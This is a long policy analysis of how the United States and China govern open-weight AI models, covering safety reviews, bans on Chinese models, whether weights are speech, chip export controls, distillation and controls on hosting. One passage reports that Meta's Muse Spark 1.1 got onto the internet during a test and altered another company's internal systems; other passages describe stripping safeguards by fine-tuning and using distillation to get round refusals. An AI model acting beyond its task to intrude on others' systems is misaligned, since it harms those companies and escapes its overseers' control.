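The White House hasn't explained why it left open models out. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless", and the administration probably wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

The first reason is weak if the reviewers measure what a model can do, because they can remove its refusals and fine-tune it before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The NSA's tests are supposed to measure hacking ability, which is as relevant to an open model as to a closed one.

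MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that excluding open-weight models from the review makes no sense. During a security test, a configuration error by an outside testing company let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the new version from the tests its predecessor needed. His case is stronger because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

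MacCarthy also argues, as Gomes does, that people can strip safeguards from closed models as well as open ones. This argument is less convincing, because the developer of a closed model can still respond when this happens.

The second reason, competition, had organised support. On July 22, 2026, while the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to it. They warned that losing access to foreign models would weaken American start-ups and help create a monopoly of AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. MacCarthy thinks this campaign, which Nvidia helped lead, "overshot its mark" by turning a good argument against a ban into an exemption from safety review.

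A review would burden small developers more than large ones. OpenAI already has secure facilities and staff to deal with the government, while a start-up might have to build a separate computing environment and lock some of its engineers out of it for a month. Closed companies could meet these requirements more easily and gain an advantage. But a review limited to the most capable models would reach few small developers. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

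The exclusion could hurt open developers. Fortune reported that some companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. If banks and hospitals start to treat a government review as a mark of quality, developers who can't get one may lose customers to closed competitors.

A better argument for the exclusion is that the United States can't easily review the open models that matter most. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government, and a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "China doesn't care about that." Ergo, the best American open model, was weaker than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro when Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1. A 30-day review would have kept Ergo private until the end of December, although anyone could already download the stronger Chinese model.

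That argument will fail as soon as an American company publishes the strongest open model. It also concerns only misuse. A tendency to break into other companies' systems, like the one Meta found, would be a new problem for everyone who builds on the model, even if stronger open models already exist. A sensible compromise would be to review an American open model only if it might be more capable than those already public, and to test its behaviour with and without safeguards. The government would have to publish the criteria, because developers can't plan a release around a secret threshold.

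### Chinese models in American companies

Because American officials can't delay a Chinese release, many proposals target the American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on this in November, after a seven-month investigation. The committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

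The committees found that Chinese open models are already in wide use because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

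The committees compare the situation to that of Huawei, whose telecoms equipment American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The committees expect AI models to be harder to replace, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the supplier raises its prices or stops publishing, and would mainly lose access to newer versions. It therefore depends less on its supplier than a carrier that needs spare parts and updates.

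The report is less persuasive on security. Uren finds its account of specific risks "a bit handwavy", because the warning that ordinary tests might miss hidden problems applies to any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. Those precautions make sense for American models too. The committees also say that Chinese models are no longer reliably six months behind in cybersecurity, but in October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking.

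The committees' 12 recommendations do not include a general ban. The table lists the main measures the US government has taken or considered, with details from Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* and Axios.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | Made public in October 2026 |
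| Ban on all Chinese models in government systems and contract work | Agencies and contractors | Recommended by the committees |
| Removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | Infrastructure operators | Recommended by the committees |
| Hosting only with guaranteed security and liability for breaches | American companies that host Chinese models | Considered in 2025 |

The idea of keeping Chinese AI out of government predates the report. Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act for this purpose in June 2025, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025).

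None of these measures would do much to stop criminals, and Amodei has argued the same about a wider ban. The committees cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly carried out with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Stopping Airbnb from using Alibaba's models for customer support would not have prevented them.

This objection doesn't settle whether the rules for agencies and infrastructure are justified, because those rules protect the user from a model that might contain a hidden flaw. A power company could reasonably avoid such a model even if every hacker already had a copy.

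MacCarthy defends a broader ban on any open model that fails a safety assessment. People usually get large models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both kinds of company. The ban would work like laws against child sexual abuse material, which don't stop every offender but make the material harder to find. That comparison is fair for casual users, but a determined attacker needs only one copy, which could come from a Chinese download site. MacCarthy acknowledges that foreign servers are the main gap and wants an agreement with China to close it. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if foreign developers had to pass its safety checks to sell there.

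The committees also want to give companies an alternative to Chinese models. They propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren thinks the United States should "kickstart its own" ecosystem rather than only obstruct China's. An American ecosystem would reduce dependence on Chinese models without taking useful models away from start-ups, but it would also add to the capable open models that attackers can use.

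Business groups are still lobbying against restrictions. In early December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", so political pressure may change some companies' choices without a law.

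### Whether weights are speech

Trump's order does not create a licensing power, but Congress could. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and that a group of business leaders has since called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Such a law would soon face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

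American courts have treated some computer code as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish encryption software. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favour in 1999, though the court later withdrew the opinion to hear the case again. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

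Legal writers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare holds that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and produce more of it.

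Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that when a chatbot names a favourite Beatle that neither its developer nor its user would choose, the answer is hard to understand as a message from one person to another. But the essay accepts that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

What the government would have to prove depends on which view the courts adopt. This is the usual test in each case:

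| A court's view of the rule | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | The rule is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| Weights are speech, but the rule concerns what they do | The aim is important, and the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary |
| Weights are speech, and the rule concerns what they express | The aim is compelling, and no less restrictive rule would achieve it |

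Preventing a pandemic would count as a compelling aim. It would be harder to show that a particular model adds to the danger and that a milder rule wouldn't work, because the evidence on marginal risk is thin. Courts are also especially suspicious of rules that stop speech before it happens, such as a requirement to get a licence before publishing.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear but recommends building the amendment's protections into any licensing scheme anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, suggests what those protections could be. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to ban a film. Later cases set looser requirements for licences that don't depend on content, but officials still need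 clear standards.

The August framework would be a poor basis for such a licence. Its key terms aren't clearly defined, and a developer couldn't easily challenge a refusal based on classified tests. This isn't a constitutional problem now because officials have no power to refuse a release. A licensing law would need published criteria, a deadline and a judge who can examine the classified evidence. These safeguards would also help developers who have no interest in the First Amendment.

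Kyle Chan of Brookings points out in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a ban on Chinese models could face the same challenge. Americans have some right to receive foreign ideas. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The State Department's complaint that Chinese models spread Beijing's narratives would therefore be a risky reason for a ban.

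National security is a safer legal justification for a ban. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, because the app collected Americans' data. But a downloaded model running on an American server need not send data to China, so the government would need different evidence to justify banning it. The government has much more freedom to decide what its own agencies and contractors use. Chan and Daniel Remler of CNAS both consider procurement rules more workable than a ban.

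### China's support for open models and its conditions

China's government could block the strongest open models before their release, but so far it has mostly encouraged them. The House committees cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Meinhardt and colleagues write that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but they see no guarantee that it will continue.

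Webster lists several benefits of open models for China. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. A company with few chips may struggle to serve its users while training its next model, and it needs fewer chips if other people run the current one.

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", and then to "ensure security and controllability". Some observers noticed only the first point. Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Chinese officials use "open source" so loosely that they could withdraw open models without dropping the term. In March, for example, state media applied it to chip designs.

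China's existing rules deal mainly with services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Much of the testing concerns political and other illegal content.

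China's 2023 rules apply only to developers that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so uploading weights to a foreign site is probably outside them, even if the same company's Chinese chatbot has to pass review. The rules still affect foreign users indirectly, because companies train some of the political restrictions into the weights. But testing whether a model avoids forbidden topics does little to measure whether it can help somebody attack a power grid.

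Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the Chinese government to stop open releases, since the largest models need expensive hardware and the authorities closely monitor the Chinese internet. An attack on Chinese systems or a demonstration that AI can help create a pathogen seems more likely to do so. Even then, officials might still allow publication but require filtered training data or better safeguards.

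Chinese officials may also expect American laboratories to encounter any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block an open release. Webster assumed that Chinese models lag American ones by about six months. If the lag is now closer to two months, as Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests, officials may have less time than they think.

Beijing appears to want more control. According to a podcast by the research firm Trivium China, the commerce ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls on models. The Jamestown Foundation expects tiered governance, in which different open models would face different rules. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could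 cover the publication of weights, which the rules for chatbots do not. They would also give China a way to test its strongest open models for dangerous abilities before anyone abroad can download them, which no American review can do.

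## Chip export controls, distillation and controls on weights

The United States can't make a Chinese developer submit a model for review, but it can try to limit the chips available for training one, which would also limit what the developer can publish. Dario Amodei wants chip controls mainly because he fears authoritarian governments, but he adds in his July statement for Anthropic that they indirectly reduce misuse by hampering the training of models "out of reach of US law".

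### From chips to models

The compute available for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their sustained speed and the length of the run. A US rule of November 2026 shows what a limit means in practice. It requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 750 of these chips running for 90 days would perform:

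750 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table shows how long the same chips would need for larger runs.

| Training run | Compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 4 years |
| A model at California's threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Over 10 years |

A developer that stayed under the limit could still train a model like V3, but not one at the current frontier. The limit also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because the same chips can then train a better model. 750 chips are more than enough to fine-tune a model that someone else has published.

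### American controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has tightened the rules several times since. In December 2025, however, the Trump administration loosened them by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Part of the reason is that Beijing wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chips and so discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin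 and Rosenwasser, 2026).

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The new rule, in force since November 19, largely closes this route. It covers data centres worldwide and counts linked ones together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run across sites. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States.

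The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in it, because BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access and Congress hasn't done so. Congress may settle the question with new legislation, since leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

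Smuggling is harder to measure. In the best-known recent case, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until November 23, 2026.

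Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect because the department left out a designation that would have extended it to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Either way, the listing came late and can't bring back any chips that have already reached China.

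### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first US controls. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers rewrote their software to minimize the delay. The United States had banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. V3 shows that the first controls left a large gap, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done without such chips.

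In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a version of V3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

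### How distillation works

DeepSeek published several smaller models along with R1, which it had made by distillation. The method has five steps:

1. Take a "student" model that has already had its ordinary training, so it knows language and many facts.
2. Collect tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises.
3. Have a stronger "teacher" model answer them, preferably with its reasoning written out.
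4. Throw away the bad answers, for example by checking the result or running the code.
5. Fine-tune the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 training examples, most of them reasoning problems. After training on them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition. The same model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

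Distillation takes less compute because the student model doesn't have to find solutions itself. In reinforcement learning, a model may make dozens of attempts at a problem, and the reward often depends only on whether the final answer was right. By contrast, a teacher model's solution gives the student something to learn from at every token. The student's developer also doesn't have to repeat the experiments and failed runs that went into building the teacher.

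But the student model's developer still needs a good model to start from, and a student trained only to imitate its teacher rarely outperforms it. Amodei accepts this, and thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones but not ahead of them.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much higher figures.

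| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Not every exchange became new training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as coming from their own models, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but outsiders can't check its logs.

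Even this much material takes little compute to learn from. Suppose that each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 useful tokens, or 46 billion in all. Training a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters on them once would take:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/320 of V3's original training, and 750 H100s could do it in less than ten hours. The tokens would cost $2.3 million at $50 per million, the price Fortune (2026) gives for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

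Anthropic argued in February that chip controls also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. On these numbers, that is only partly true. A developer needs many chips to train the student model before distillation, and perhaps for reinforcement learning afterwards, but very few for the imitation itself.

Distillation also matters for the safety of open weights, because a closed model's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its outputs. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that holds generally, the developer of a closed model can't keep such abilities out of open models just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions.

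Refusals may still help limit distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu wanted Fable's hacking skills for GLM-5.3 but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

### The accusations over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable 5's price. Within a week, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

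Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, its spokesperson argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be copies, and that American companies distil Chinese models themselves. Thinking Machines, for one, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its open model Inkling. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic says the Chinese companies broke its terms of service.

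*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers pointed out that Kratsios had given no evidence. Others found real advances in K3. In Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University singles out a design that lets the model process large amounts of data with less memory.

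Anthropic's September report supports the broader claim that Moonshot collected Claude's answers for training. Its support for the claim about Fable is weaker, because it describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at the Opus models. Fable was also unavailable for the second half of June and returned only 15 days before K3's launch, which would leave enough time for some late fine-tuning but not much else.

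Both sides could be partly right, since a model can have an original architecture and still learn from another model's answers. Only Moonshot could measure how much K3 gained from Claude's answers, because that would require retraining K3 without them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sensibly asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

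Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This may have been legal under BIS's old advice. BIS now says exporters already needed a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, but lawyers dispute that reading.

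### Ordinary and unlawful distillation

The July industry letter, which Microsoft published, defends distillation as "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation". Anthropic agrees that the technique itself is legitimate. Large developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and a start-up can use an open model to produce training data for a specialised one. A law against training on another model's outputs would affect both practices.

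The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem, so their position is close to Amodei's. Deciding which efforts are unlawful is difficult. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. A paying customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract, while someone who opens accounts with stolen credit cards commits fraud. A law could target fraud without restricting distillation itself. But American courts would have trouble enforcing it against a company in Beijing, which is one reason US officials have threatened sanctions.

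### How far the controls have held China back

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have failed. Over three years of tightening, they write, the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed.

The narrowing gap is weaker evidence against export controls than it looks, because the controls were never very strict. Chinese developers could buy H800s until late 2023 and rent better chips abroad until November 2026. If Anthropic is right, they also learned from American models throughout 2026. Loose controls didn't stop them from catching up, but the record doesn't show how far ahead they would be today with unlimited chips.

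The first signs of what stricter measures might do came in late November. People familiar with the companies told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 might appear around mid-2027.

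Anonymous sources made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and both companies are already adapting. Moonshot is looking for more chips to rent in Europe. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Even very effective controls on China would delay open-weight models by only a limited amount, because American companies publish them too. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the open frontier would fall back a few months, to the level of the best American open model, and would then advance as fast as American developers released better ones.

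### The first control on weights

The Biden administration also tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. According to Cleary Trade Watch, the rule created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The category excluded all published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open one. A single very strong open release could therefore have exempted many closed models.

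In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights remained in the regulations, without effect, until the remote-access rule formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The exclusion of published weights followed the general principle that American export regulations don't apply to most technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. Requiring a licence to send a file to a foreign company makes little sense if the company can download it anyway. The principle also protects scientists who publish their results, and it lets the government avoid the First Amendment problems it faced over encryption.

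Encryption is also the main precedent for an exception. After the court cases of the 1990s, programmers could publish encryption source code freely if they notified the government, and since 2021 most have no longer had to give notice. Under a similar rule for weights, developers would have to notify officials of a release but would not have to delay it.

BIS could try to rewrite its regulations to cover published weights, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge and would have to explain how developers could comply. Just Security points out that developers would need to check who their users are, which would end open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks.

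The exclusion for published weights can have odd results. A control like 4E091 might require a licence to send weights to ten vetted researchers abroad, but would not require one to post the same weights publicly.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was the first US export control on AI models themselves. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's customers had only received text from its servers, never the weights, so lawyers questioned whether access to a hosted model is an export.

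The US government eased the order on June 26, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The EU had lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the directive and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the directive. Z.ai must have trained the model well before June 12, so the directive can have affected only the timing and the advertising, though it did give customers a reason to take the advertising seriously.

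### Stricter control of closed models

American export law can therefore restrict a closed model more tightly than an equally capable open one.

| How people get the model | Can the US require an export licence? | Can the developer enforce a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's servers | It did so in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds | Yes, by closing accounts |
| As unpublished weights | Yes, with a control like that of 2025 | Yes, unless the weights leak |
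| As published weights | Not under the present regulations | No |

If the aim is to prevent misuse, the law restricts the wrong kind of model, because only a closed model has a developer who can still monitor it and repair its safeguards. The law makes more sense in terms of enforcement, because a government can only usefully restrict access that someone can cut off.

The difference gives developers some reason to publish, but probably not a strong one. Anthropic is unlikely to give away its main product to escape a licence requirement. A company that earns its money from chips or advertising has less to lose, and might publish its best model rather than risk an order like the one of June 12.

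The effect on customers may be larger. Such orders push them towards open models, which nobody can switch off. Some of the people the orders are meant to keep from dangerous abilities can use open models too. Where an open model is good enough for their purposes, restricting the closed one mainly inconveniences legitimate users.

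## Controls on the computers that run open models

American export rules generally don't apply to weights that a developer has published. But anyone running the model needs a capable enough computer, and often a company that rents out the computer, hosts the model or supplies the file. Governments could impose legal obligations on those companies or require controls in the chips. The effect of these measures would depend largely on how much computing power the model needs.

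### The memory a model needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the computer's memory. The weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Unlike the formula for compute, this one counts every parameter, because the model may need any of them for the next token. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token, according to NVIDIA (2026), but the machine has to hold them all. At 4 bits each, they take up:

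(2.8 × 10^12) × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone need at least ten chips. In practice, running the model takes a few more, because Moonshot AI stores some parts of it more precisely, which brings the files to 1.56 terabytes, and the machine also needs memory for the text it is working on. One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that K3 took 13 minutes to load on 16 H200s, then wrote about 17 tokens per second for a single request, or 147 in total for 54 requests at once.

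People can also compress a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which reduces its quality somewhat. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits on a single machine with eight H200s. The table gives approximate sizes for the weights alone.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights | A machine that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each |
| Kimi K3, compressed further | 2.5 | 875 GB | One server with eight H200s |
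| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 60 GB | A well-equipped gaming PC |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | 14 GB | A good laptop |

OpenAI recommends a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory for gpt-oss-120b. Cybernews' *I ran a 120 billion parameter AI model on a budget GPU* describes running it at 15 to 20 tokens per second on a home PC with 64 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 20-gigabyte graphics card. This works because the model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, so slower memory is good enough.

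The same method should work for K3 on a large server without AI chips. Each token requires reading about 52 gigabytes of weights (104 billion parameters at half a byte each). A server that has two terabytes of ordinary memory and can read it at 500 gigabytes per second could therefore generate at most about ten tokens per second. That is too slow for a business but fast enough for one user willing to wait. A rule that covers only AI chips would not apply to this server.

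### From the data centre to the laptop

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53, though it did slightly worse than o1 on difficult science questions. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

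*Small models, big threats* (2026) analysed more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the model size needed for a competitive score had fallen up to tenfold in a year. It also simulated the computing power needed for several harmful social campaigns and found that consumer hardware was enough for many of them.

More recent evidence comes mostly from hobbyists. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) reports that many compressed versions of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models run on computers with 32 gigabytes of memory or less. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook. Each passed at least 80 of 87 checks, mostly on routine jobs such as extracting data from text. Lasn also tested the smallest model on harder work, where it wrote correct text-search patterns in only two or three of six cases. A laptop model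 can therefore be useful to a spammer even if it can't break into a company network.

The best open models of any size have trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If models that run on a gaming card still trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, an ability that appears in a large open model reaches home computers two to eight months later. This estimate is rough because the two lags come from different years, and the ability to carry out long hacking tasks may take longer to reach small models. Still, controls on data centres probably only delay the misuse of any given ability.

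### Identity checks on people who rent chips

A cloud company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not which model is running.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the providers would also have had to report transactions that could result in the training of certain large models. Running K3 would not have required a report, and the rule would not have covered American customers. The rule was still a proposal when AGORA archived its text in March 2025 as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

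A better rule for open models would count all use of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. According to the paper, identity checks are feasible in the near term, but a customer can split the work between several providers. The providers would have to share their records to detect this.

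Identity checks would identify people who rent many chips under their own names, and might deter others who don't want their use recorded. They would miss anyone who uses their own machine, rents from a provider in a country that doesn't require the checks, or has a convincing false identity.

The checks would intrude only modestly on privacy if they started at a high level of use, since cloud companies already keep billing records. They would intrude much more if a student had to hand over a passport to rent one chip for an afternoon. The 2024 proposal was broad in the kinds of services it covered. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that its definition of cloud services included proxy services and systems that look up web addresses.

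### Duties on firms that host models

Many people use open models through a company that runs the model for them. That company can see their requests, filter answers, limit how much each customer uses and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern models while they run and finds that commercial products already exist for 15 of them. The ratings cover large commercial providers and measure whether a product exists, not whether it would stop an attacker. None of the 20 is adequate against a host with the resources of a state. But while fine-tuning a model can remove safeguards in its weights, it doesn't remove a host's filters.

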